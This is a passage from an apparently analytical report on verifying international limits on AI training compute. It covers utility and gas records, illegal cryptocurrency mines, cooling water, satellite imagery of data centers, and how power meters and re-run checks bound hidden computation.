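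The example understates the verifier's chances, because a violator who splits the same computing capacity among small sites creates more targets. Replacing one 10-megawatt site takes a hundred 100-kilowatt sites. If 1,000 small sites replaced ten large ones, the test would find 900 of them, and nearly 1% of its alarms would be real. Finding a few would be enough to expose the violation, but inspectors would visit about 110 innocent customers for each hidden site they found.

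It is too favorable in another respect, because the first row counts only data centers. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also draw 10 megawatts around the clock. EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each.

A verifier could dismiss most false alarms without a visit, for example by looking up an address and finding a hospital there. Desk checks like this might make the search easy at 10 megawatts and manageable at 1 megawatt. EIA's estimate of 1,400 filers suggests that the United States has about that many known data centers above 1 megawatt, if each files one form. At 100 kilowatts, though, desk checks would have to clear 99.9% of the false alarms to leave a hundred.

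### Data centers with few AI chips

Identifying a data center from its electricity use does not establish that it holds AI chips, because many data centers run websites, banking, email and company databases on ordinary processors. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2024 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* counts these conventional servers separately from "accelerated" ones, which contain AI chips or similar processors. It put accelerated servers at a little over 40 of the 176 terawatt-hours that US data centers used in 2023, or less than a quarter. The AI share has certainly risen since then, because most of the new demand comes from AI.

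Those are shares of electricity. The share of buildings with many AI chips is probably lower, because AI companies concentrate their chips in a few very large sites. This concentration helps the verifier find the largest sites, since a new 100-megawatt data center is now more likely than not to be for AI. It also means that most of the data centers below 10 megawatts on any list will be irrelevant.

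Better reporting forms could help. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for mandatory reporting that separates training from inference. EU operators report only whether they use a data center themselves or rent it out. A question about AI chips would be easy to add. A violator would lie, but the false answer would itself be a violation, which an inspector can prove by inspecting the building.

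### Power that never passes the utility's meter

Behind-the-meter generation is a more serious weakness because it removes the site from the utility's records altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a relatively easy way to avoid power monitoring at any scale.

It is also becoming normal for data centers to have their own power supply. Grid connections are slow, voters are angry about electricity prices, and the Trump administration has encouraged data center developers to build their own power plants. Senator Warren's office cites a March 2026 pledge by seven companies to build, bring or buy their own generation. The Institute for Energy Research repeats a count by the research company Cleanview of at least 46 data centers with behind-the-meter power, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts.

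Most of those 56 gigawatts cannot be running yet. If they ran constantly, they would use about 490 terawatt-hours a year, more than the 415 that the European Commission gives for all the world's data centers. The count includes what developers intend to build. If they build even a quarter of it, large data centers with little or no grid supply will be common, and verifiers will no longer be able to treat them as suspicious.

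Generating power on site also leaves traces. A gas plant that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 25 megawatts of gas to produce 10 megawatts of power, or about 57,000 cubic metres a day. A supplier has to deliver that gas and usually meters it. The generators also need a permit in most places, and they give off heat and exhaust. On-site generation is therefore a smaller problem than the objection suggests for a verifier who can see gas and permit records as well as electricity records. But the verifier then needs records from several more agencies and companies, and if an agreement gives inspectors only the electricity utility's records, they will miss off-grid sites.

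Surveys of operators are starting to capture on-site generation at declared sites. EIA's trials asked about it and the EU rules require operators to meter it, but neither helps with operators who never report.

### What happened to illegal cryptocurrency mines

Several governments have banned or restricted cryptocurrency mining and have already tried to find hidden operations through their electricity use. Miners run specialised chips day and night to earn digital coins such as bitcoin. Like AI data centers, mining operations use a large, steady amount of electricity, give off a lot of heat, and can make enough money to be worth hiding.

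China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, when it hosted more than any other country. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks where bitcoin miners are, China's share of the world total fell to zero in July and August, but was back at 22% in September and still 21% in January 2022. The Centre concluded that a substantial underground industry had formed, relying partly on off-grid electricity and on small, scattered sites. At the efficiency of typical machines at the time, mining at the September level would have used about 2 gigawatts, equivalent to two hundred 10-megawatt sites. It continued for at least some months even though China has a powerful government and a state-owned grid.

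The Cambridge figures are estimates based on data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings. A pool locates its members by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise. The Centre thought it likely that many Chinese miners had never stopped and had only appeared to be abroad in July and August. So the figures are good evidence that mining continued, but weaker evidence of how much.

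Malaysia has had more success finding individual sites. In November 2025 its energy ministry said that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020 to 13,827 premises that mined cryptocurrency with stolen electricity. At around half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is an average of about 185 megawatts, or 13 kilowatts for each of the premises if they all ran the whole time. Most of them probably ran for less time and drew more power. Even so, they were tiny compared with the data centers this search is meant to find, and smaller than most of the supermarkets in the false-alarm example.

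Tenaga Nasional could find the mines because their operators were stealing electricity. Theft opens a gap between the electricity that enters a neighbourhood and the electricity that customers there pay for. A utility can trace that gap street by street and has a strong financial reason to do so. A hidden AI data center that pays its bills opens no such gap and gives the utility no such reason to investigate. Malaysia's record therefore shows that utilities can find very small loads when the electricity is unpaid for, which is much easier than identifying a particular kind of paying customer. The ministry's figure also leaves out any mines that Tenaga Nasional failed to find.

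In Iran, cryptocurrency miners need a license and pay a higher price for electricity, so many operate without one. When the government suspended all mining in May 2021 because of blackouts, President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85% of it was unlicensed. His figure was an estimate, but it suggests that most of the industry was still unlicensed after two years of licensing. The state electricity company has offered rewards to people who report illegal mines, probably because it can't reliably find them from meter readings.

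In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) used an emergency procedure to order American cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to drop the survey and destroy the answers it had received.

Cryptocurrency mines can cause false alarms in a search for AI data centers. According to reports from June 2026, one cryptocurrency network drew 112 megawatts running GPUs, the same type of chip as the H100, without doing any AI work. An inspector who found GPUs at a site would still have to determine what they were computing.

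Anyone can use public data to estimate the total computing power of Bitcoin miners, including illegal ones, because Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining to that total. Researchers could therefore tell that mining had survived China's ban even when they could not locate it. AI training has no comparable public measure, so a verifier who found no hidden sites would not know whether there were none or the search had failed.

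## Cooling water and waste heat as signs of a data center

A site that generates its own power does not appear in the utility's records, but it still has to get rid of its heat. Chips do no lasting mechanical or chemical work, and fans, pumps and power supplies do very little, so a data center that uses 100 megawatts of electricity gives off about 100 megawatts of heat.

Operators can use some of this heat, though its temperature is fairly low. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "continuous low-grade waste heat" and studies whether heat pumps could raise its temperature enough to help capture carbon dioxide from the air. The heat would still end up outdoors after passing through the additional equipment.

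### How much water evaporation takes

Water absorbs a lot of heat when it evaporates, about 2.43 megajoules per kilogram at 30°C. A megawatt-hour is 3,600 megajoules, which gives the water needed to remove it:

**3,600 MJ ÷ 2.43 MJ per kg ≈ 1,480 kg, or about 1.5 cubic metres per MWh**

A 100-megawatt site gives off 2,400 megawatt-hours of heat a day. If evaporation removes all of it, the site loses about 3,600 cubic metres of water a day, roughly what 3,000 American households use. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the H100 example, which uses 98 gigawatt-hours, would evaporate about 147,000 cubic metres, or nearly 60 Olympic swimming pools.

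Real sites can need less or more water than this. In cool weather the outside air carries off part of the heat without evaporation, so the site needs less. But evaporation leaves minerals behind, and operators have to drain some of the water and replace it before the minerals clog the equipment. A site that drains one litre for every three it evaporates takes in 2 cubic metres per megawatt-hour instead of 1.5.

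### Cooling without evaporation

Evaporative cooling usually takes place in cooling towers, where fans draw air through falling warm water and some of the water escapes as vapour. In dry cooling, fans blow outside air over sealed coils, as in a car radiator, so no water evaporates. On hot days, a refrigeration machine called an air-cooled chiller provides extra cooling.

"Closed-loop" cooling is a more confusing term because it describes only the pipes that carry heat away from the chips. The operator fills the loop once, and the same liquid circulates for years. The loop can pass its heat to a cooling tower, which evaporates as much water as it would without a closed loop, or to a dry cooler, which evaporates none. An operator's announcement of closed-loop cooling therefore doesn't show how much water the site will use.

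Some large AI sites use almost no water for cooling. Epoch AI used satellite images to identify the cooling units at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as air-cooled chillers. It estimates that each building there can draw 147 megawatts. Cooling one building by evaporation would take about 5,300 cubic metres of water a day at full load, whereas air-cooled chillers need almost none.

Operators' averages are also well below the theoretical 1.5. Microsoft reported that its data centers used 0.30 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing (0.30 cubic metres per megawatt-hour) in its 2024 financial year. That year it introduced a design for new AI data centers that evaporates no water for cooling. This design uses some extra electricity because air removes heat less efficiently than evaporating water does.

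### What a water bill can confirm

High water use is good evidence of heat if the water evaporates on site and doesn't go down the drain. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep the water use of Google's data centers there secret, but dropped the case in 2022 and disclosed that they had used about 355 million gallons (1.3 million cubic metres) in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water used in the city. At 1.5 to 2 cubic metres per megawatt-hour, that implies an average heat load of roughly 75 to 100 megawatts.

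Someone who read that bill without knowing the customer could tell that something in The Dalles gave off a lot of heat, but not that it was a data center. Power stations and refineries also evaporate water, and a food factory may buy just as much for its products.

How much a site stands out also depends on the town's water capacity. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compared the water demands of ten US sites with the capacity of their host communities and found that demand ranged from 0.2% to 134% of capacity. A water manager could hardly overlook a site at the upper end of that range, but would have no particular reason to look into one at the lower end.

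A verifier can rule out a large data center from a low electricity bill if the site has no generators of its own, but not from a low water bill. Low water use isn't suspicious either, because dry cooling is now an ordinary commercial choice.

Water is more useful for checking sites a verifier already knows about. If a declared site has cooling towers and its operator says the chips are off, water use should fall to nearly nothing. Records for such a check exist in some places, such as the EU, where annual data center forms cover water use as well as energy. The United States has no national equivalent yet.

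### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Whatever cooling an operator chooses, a large site needs a lot of equipment to pass heat to the air, and most of that equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI uses this to estimate the power of data centers from satellite images. Its analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. They then apply statistical relationships, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, between a unit's visible features and the heat it can remove. Two formulas convert the result into electrical power:

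**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**total power = IT power × peak PUE**

IT power is what the computers and their network equipment use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources in the building, such as power supplies and lights.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts based on these measurements. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to 212 megawatts using standard engineering conversions.

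Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity have been closer to reference values from other sources than manufacturers' specifications would suggest. According to those specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but the estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference values, only two of which were confirmed cooling capacities. Epoch AI more cautiously expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even that error is small for a verifier, because converting electricity into FLOP adds uncertainty of a factor of 5 to 20.

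Bigger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the analysts applied the cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of its size. The units were air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers are even harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

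Permits provide a check on the images because they list the diesel generators that most data centers keep for emergencies. Operators have often bought enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, although this is less true of the largest new AI sites. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on cooling, chips, company statements and other evidence, and found that they ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites a wider range, 200 to 500 megawatts, from the cooling method for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the published figure was 300.

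Floor area is another possible guide to a data center's power use. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used floor area, local climate and other features to estimate missing power figures in a dataset of 403 large American sites. Floor area works less well for identifying AI data centers, as a Chinese example shows.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

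Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found that the buildings in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers than the others. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers and therefore need more cooling, so the north zone is unlikely to hold many of them. An analyst who knew only the floor area would have counted the north zone as AI computing capacity.

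That left four buildings with dense cooling, and the cooling model gave them a combined IT capacity of 286 megawatts. The images also showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around the fans, both of which suggested that buildings were running. The ghosts appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and a moving blade shifts in between.

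Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page that tracks the site building by building, estimates that only 170 megawatts of IT power are in use. The fourth building had not started up, and the page assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the wider Horinger area. This occupancy rate cannot be determined from the images, and assuming full racks instead would make the estimate for the running buildings about a third higher.

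To estimate computing capacity from power, Cottier and Bye inferred which chips the site held from Huawei's estimated sales and an assumed four months between sale and installation. Their result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the same 170 megawatts powered H100 servers, at 1,275 watts per chip, the site would hold about 133,000 H100s.

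The Horinger case is encouraging for verification, but it was an easy one. Construction began in October 2023 with an official ceremony, and Huawei had published documents about the servers, so the analysts knew where to look and roughly what they were looking at. They also had to wait for pictures, and the page's timeline has a ten-week gap between its entries for June 7 and August 18, 2026. At 40% utilization, 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, about half the length of that gap.

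### Thermal images

A thermal camera on a satellite could show whether a data center's cooling equipment is removing heat, whereas an ordinary satellite image shows only that the equipment is there. SatVu (2025), a British company, published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, with details as small as 3.5 metres, and described it as revealing "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that the image was an old one from a satellite whose camera had since failed, and that the company had no working camera in orbit at the time. The replacement satellite launched in March 2026.

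The mine is one of the largest data centers in the United States, so the image is weak evidence about small sites. A thermal image also does not directly show how many megawatts a site uses, because the camera measures surface temperature and most of a data center's heat leaves in moving air or water vapour. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research, which seems right.

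### The detection floor near 10 megawatts

Measuring a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from news reports, company announcements or social media before it buys any images. Its analysts sometimes find sites by eye, as they did when they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. By December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the rest is missing because the project concentrates on the largest sites and has only recently expanded beyond the United States, not because it is hidden.

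The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and its study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to its six main methods of verification.

Identifying which of the millions of buildings in satellite images are data centers is probably harder than paying for the images. Commercial images start at around $15 per square kilometre, so covering all of China once would cost about $140 million at the lowest price. Sharper images cost more, but governments also have their own satellites.

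The best evidence on detecting data centers from satellite images comes from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to classify buildings as data centers or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four misses are limited evidence that the program cannot find small data centers, because a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The perfect score above 10 megawatts also does not show how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake in a search of a whole country.

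The floor is more believable because large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller sites use the same equipment as many other buildings. The table combines the water calculation with the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected on cooling equipment.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Heat | Water per day if all the heat goes into evaporation | Typical cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
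|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 360 m³ | Cooling towers, large water-cooled chillers | 43% of those above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 36 m³ | Air-cooled chillers | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.6 m³ | Small outdoor condensers | 43% |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of tall cooling towers looks out of place. The 3% in the first row would not narrow the search much by itself, because the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings and almost all are smaller than 18,500 square metres. The site stands out because it has so much cooling for the size of the building. A dry-cooled site of the same size should stand out for the same reason, since an air-cooled chiller removes very roughly 1 megawatt of heat and the building would need about ten.

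One or two chillers can cool a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same long metal boxes on their roofs or beside their walls, so sharper images would show more clearly that the boxes are chillers but not what kind of building they cool. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with outdoor units like those of an ordinary air conditioner. It gives off 100 kilowatts of heat, no more than many shops and offices.

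Ten megawatts is therefore a reasonable estimate of the size below which a data center's visible signs fade, but it comes from one open study and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Amazon's buildings without visible fans probably draw more than 10 megawatts each, so even some large sites that nobody is hiding lack the most useful sign.

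## How much hidden computation a power reading can rule out

At a declared site, a verifier doesn't have to estimate power from cooling towers, because it can install a meter. Suppose that it trusts the meter, and that the operator has listed all the work its chips did. The verifier can then ask how much more computing the site could have done than the operator declared. (Whether that computing was training is a separate question.)

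Every operation uses some energy, so the answer has an upper limit. The verifier takes the energy that the declared work does not explain and divides it by the least energy that an operation could use on that hardware:

**covert compute ≤ unexplained energy ÷ least energy per FLOP**

If 5% of the electricity at a 100-megawatt site is unexplained for 90 days, the gap is 5 megawatts for 2,160 hours, or 10.8 GWh. At the H100 example's rate of 98 GWh per 10²⁶ FLOP, that is enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU AI Act's threshold.

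But that rate describes an ordinary training run, and an upper limit has to allow for the most energy-efficient one. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 16-bit operation in an H100's arithmetic units, leaving out memory, cooling and the rest of the server. At 0.52 picojoules, 10.8 GWh would be enough for 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times as much. No real run could be that efficient with 16-bit numbers, although 8-bit numbers would reduce the energy per operation.

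Most of the unexplained power comes from not knowing how much electricity the declared work should have used, and little of it comes from meter error. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) lists common accuracy classes of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% for electricity meters. Even at 0.5%, the error at a 100-megawatt site is half a megawatt, a tenth of the unexplained power in the example.

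### Deriving the bound

Kimpson and colleagues calculated the size of this uncertainty. They assume the meter is perfectly accurate, the declared work really ran, and the operator controls everything else. A chip's power is its speed (in operations per second) times the energy per operation, plus an overhead it draws whether or not it is computing.

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sits in memory and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same multiplication on an Nvidia A100 in 60 combinations of format, values and memory location, and measured from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. Number format accounted for a factor of 13.5, the values for 1.88 and memory location for 1.04. They could not vary the voltage on their machine, but estimate from device physics that it would contribute a further factor of about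 1.5.

A verifier who has checked that the declared work used 16-bit numbers faces a much narrower range, 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. That is still a factor of two. If the reading is high, the declared work may have been expensive, or it may have been cheap and something else was running too. The verifier can raise an alarm only when the total exceeds the most that honest work could have used, so it has to tolerate this much:

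**unexplained energy = declared FLOP × (highest − lowest energy per FLOP) + (highest − lowest overhead energy)**

Covert compute also needs time on the chips, which gives another limit:

**covert compute ≤ chip time left over by the declared work × peak speed**

The bound is whichever limit is smaller. Kimpson and colleagues call it β and express it as a fraction of the operations that the chip could have done at its 16-bit peak over the same period. With their A100 measurements, and with *h* as the utilization that the declared work accounts for, it comes to:

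**β = the smaller of 0.26 + 2.14*h* and 2(1 − *h*)**

The 2.14 is the 1.09-picojoule spread in the energy used per declared operation, divided by 0.51 picojoules, the least energy an extra operation could use. Kimpson and colleagues found that minimum by adding increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed ten-second window and measuring how much energy use rose per added operation. The 0.26 comes from the overhead, which they put between 59.8 and 101.0 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the 41.2-watt difference could power operations at 26% of the chip's 16-bit peak rate. The 2 is there because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

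### Between 0.41 and 1.16 of a chip

The energy limit rises as the declared work increases, because more work means more uncertainty about how much energy it used. The time limit falls as declared work increases. The two limits cross at a declared utilization of 42%, where β is 1.16, so in the worst case the verifier can't rule out covert compute larger than the most the chip could have done in its declared format.

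This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every unknown takes the value most favorable to the operator, a combination that may not be achievable by any real schedule. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of runs with the same declared work and matched energy use, one honest and one with hidden work added. The energy check accepted runs with hidden work of up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case on their hardware is between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is a poor result.

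The power reading looks even less useful when compared with what a verifier could conclude without a meter. At 40% utilization, the time limit alone gives a bound of 1.2, and the energy limit gives 1.11. The power reading therefore rules out almost nothing beyond what the list of chips and the declared work already rule out, and above 42% utilization it rules out nothing more.

If covert work has to use 16-bit numbers, β falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider that a fair assumption for training, because the A100's 8-bit format handles only integers and is unsuitable for pre-training a leading model. Newer chips have an 8-bit format that suits training, so the 0.66 figure probably doesn't apply to them.

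These numbers also call for caution because they come from one chip model, older than the H100, and from the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to a whole site, where an operator can also choose how to spread work among chips.

A verifier could avoid estimating energy per operation by counting the hours that chips were active. In a version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier works out how many chip-hours the declared work would have needed if the operator had run it efficiently, and treats the rest as unexplained. It is hard to decide what counts as efficient. An honest operator who achieves 40% utilization can account for only 74% of its chip-hours if the standard is 54%, and only 44% if the standard is 90%, which is roughly the highest utilization that Baker and colleagues cite for any workload. Lowering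 the standard would leave fewer of an honest operator's chip-hours unexplained, but it would also let a dishonest operator hide more computation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help operators reach the standard, perhaps with compensation.

### Re-running declared work

The most useful addition to a meter is to have the verifier rerun parts of the declared work on hardware it controls. The operator supplies the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different points in the run, and the verifier repeats short stretches to check whether each saved copy produces the next.

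The verifier can check that the declared work really ran by repeating a small random sample of it. If the work did not run, all the electricity attributed to it could have powered something else, and the bound would not hold. If 5% of the stretches in a record are false, 60 random checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time. Random checks can miss a record with only a few false stretches, so Baker and colleagues propose adding tests that take little computation and cover every stretch. They acknowledge that few experiments have measured how well such tests resist a determined operator.

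By re-running the declared work, the verifier can also measure its energy use instead of relying on the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and can check how many operations the chips repeated to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Without a check, an operator could falsely attribute the extra 50% to repeated operations.

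Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the A100 fractions to a 100-megawatt site with 71,400 H100s, which could perform 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at their peak 16-bit rate. This column is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the fractions for H100s or for a whole site.

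| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Covert compute not excluded at the 100 MW site (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Its energy cost, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Covert work costs at least as much as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| The chips' overhead is that of chips in use | 0.059 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

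The verifier can rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP at this site only if β is below 0.18, which it achieves only in the third row. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP could stay hidden in every row.

β falls from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because the voltage changes with the clock and the energy per operation changes with the voltage. If the operator can change the clock unobserved, β returns to about 1 and re-running the work gains the verifier very little. Kimpson and colleagues discuss locked clocks, clock readings certified by the chip and antennas beside the racks, and conclude that none of these is ready to use. The 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's hardware matches the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, which is close enough, but a gap of 0.2 picojoules, chosen to illustrate the difference between makers'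 chips, would raise β to 0.54.

The fall to 0.071 assumes that the operator's hidden computation is useful work. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments were multiplications by zero, which produce nothing of value. When Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model on real text, an operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much. Covert training would probably use more energy per operation than multiplying by zero. But they measured only two configurations of one layer of one model, and they say that 2.53 picojoules is not a minimum for useful work in general.

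Re-running is also intrusive because the operator has to hand over code and model parameters, which Scher and Thiergart think governments may one day guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. They propose re-running the work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which they estimate would take one to six years to build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a device that records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving the data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This would support the declaration, but it would not measure how much energy the work should have used.

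### Chips that are off, capped or busy

The formula gives very different results for the three kinds of limit on training. In the last row of this table, the declared work is inference or other permitted computing at 40% utilization.

| State of the chips | β from the power reading | β with re-running at a known clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0 | 0 |
| Switched on but idle | 0.26 | 0.26 |
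| Held to 10% of peak speed | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Doing permitted work | 1.11 | 0.30 |

A chip without power can't compute, so verifying a shutdown requires no estimate of energy per operation and no declaration to check. Any electricity that reaches the chips is a violation. The upper bound on hidden computation stays low even if the verifier has only one meter for the whole site. If lighting, security and other equipment at the 100-megawatt site draw half a megawatt, they use 1.08 GWh over 90 days, enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP at the ordinary H100 rate and 7.5 × 10²⁴ at 0.52 picojoules per operation. The verifier could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP without entering the building.

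Leaving the chips on but idle gives up much of this advantage. An idle A100 draws between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it has just been doing, so the verifier can't tell from the total whether a high reading comes from warm idle chips or working ones. An agreement that suspends training should therefore require operators to cut the power to the chips.

The same reasoning applies to a cap. If an operator slows every chip to a tenth of its peak, the verifier has to allow for every chip's overhead, which makes up more than half of the 0.47. If the operator instead switches off nine chips in ten, only the remaining tenth can run hidden computation, and the worst case for the whole site is a tenth of 1.16, or about 0.12. Capping the number of powered chips is therefore much easier to verify than capping their speed, even though both allow the same amount of declared computing.

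Hidden computation is hardest to rule out at a site doing permitted work. The site has a good reason to use a lot of electricity, the energy its declared work needs is uncertain by a factor of two, and chips at normal utilization run far below their theoretical peak. Re-running the declared work removes most of the uncertainty about its energy use, but not the uncertainty about overhead.

### Where to put the meter

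A verifier could meter the grid connection, the building, each rack of servers or each chip. The grid connection is the easiest to meter, since the utility usually has a meter there and a few standard instruments can cover the whole site. But the reading includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and leaves out any power generated on site. If the verifier knows only that PUE is between 1.1 and 1.2, the computers at a 100-megawatt site could be using from 83 to 91 megawatts. That gap is larger than the 5% in the first example.

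A meter inside the building that measures only the computers' power supply removes the uncertainty about cooling. It reveals little to a foreign inspector beyond the size of the load, which EU operators already have to report separately.

Meters on racks or individual servers show which machines are running, so they can be used to check a shutdown or a cap on the number of powered chips. At the example site, metering each eight-chip server would take about 8,900 meters. Meters can be accurate enough for this. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a laboratory meter on a four-H100 server with an error of 0.07% plus 0.04% of its measuring range. But the chips account for only about 55% of the rated power of a common H100 server.

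Metering each chip removes that uncertainty too. Baker and colleagues warn that this may require changing the server's design, and that covering every data center chip would take millions of sensors. They suggest one sensor per rack if the verifier can accept larger errors.

Chips have built-in power sensors, but the operator controls them and they are not always accurate. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia chips and found that the built-in sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only 25% of the running time. *PowerSensor3* (2025) compared built-in readings with those from an external instrument and found close agreement on an AMD chip but much less on an Nvidia one. External sensors can also have gaps in what they measure. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to a single chip's power supply to check what kind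 of work the chip was doing. The probe measured changes in current but did not measure voltage, so it could not measure total energy use.

Chip-level power meters are hardly worth paying for until the verifier can re-run the declared work at a known clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues measured power on the chip itself, with no cooling or other equipment to subtract, and still arrived at 1.16. Measuring closer to the chip reduces the uncertainty about overhead, but most of the 1.16 comes from the energy used by the declared work. Once the verifier can re-run that work, overhead makes up about 70% of what remains, and measuring it directly would lower the best case from 0.059 to 0.030.

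Operators also have reasons to refuse sensors placed close to the chips. Researchers have recovered details of a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip and from power readings available to software, so such sensors could be used for spying. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) predicts that realistic agreements will rarely allow such close access. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that both sides have vetted, with inspectors reading the logs on site under the owner's supervision.

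A verifier can compare meters at several levels, much as a utility traces stolen electricity. If more power enters a building than its rack meters and known losses account for, a hidden cable or an unreported machine may be drawing the difference. According to Parshall, the Canadian utility BC Hydro compared readings across about 9,000 devices in this way and cut annual theft by more than 80%. Parshall also found that two meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. If meters at a 100-megawatt site agreed that closely, the comparison would reveal a gap of 20 kilowatts, the load of about 14 H100s. It would not reveal extra work on chips that the verifier already meters.

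## Whether power readings can tell training from other work

A verifier can't tell training from inference by total electricity use, so checking a ban that covers only training requires other evidence. The most promising evidence is how power use changes from second to second.

### Why training has a rhythm

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run the model on a batch of examples. In the backward pass, they work out how each parameter contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Then they update the parameters. In a large run, each chip handles part of the batch. The chips must combine their results at every step, so they all wait for the slowest one.

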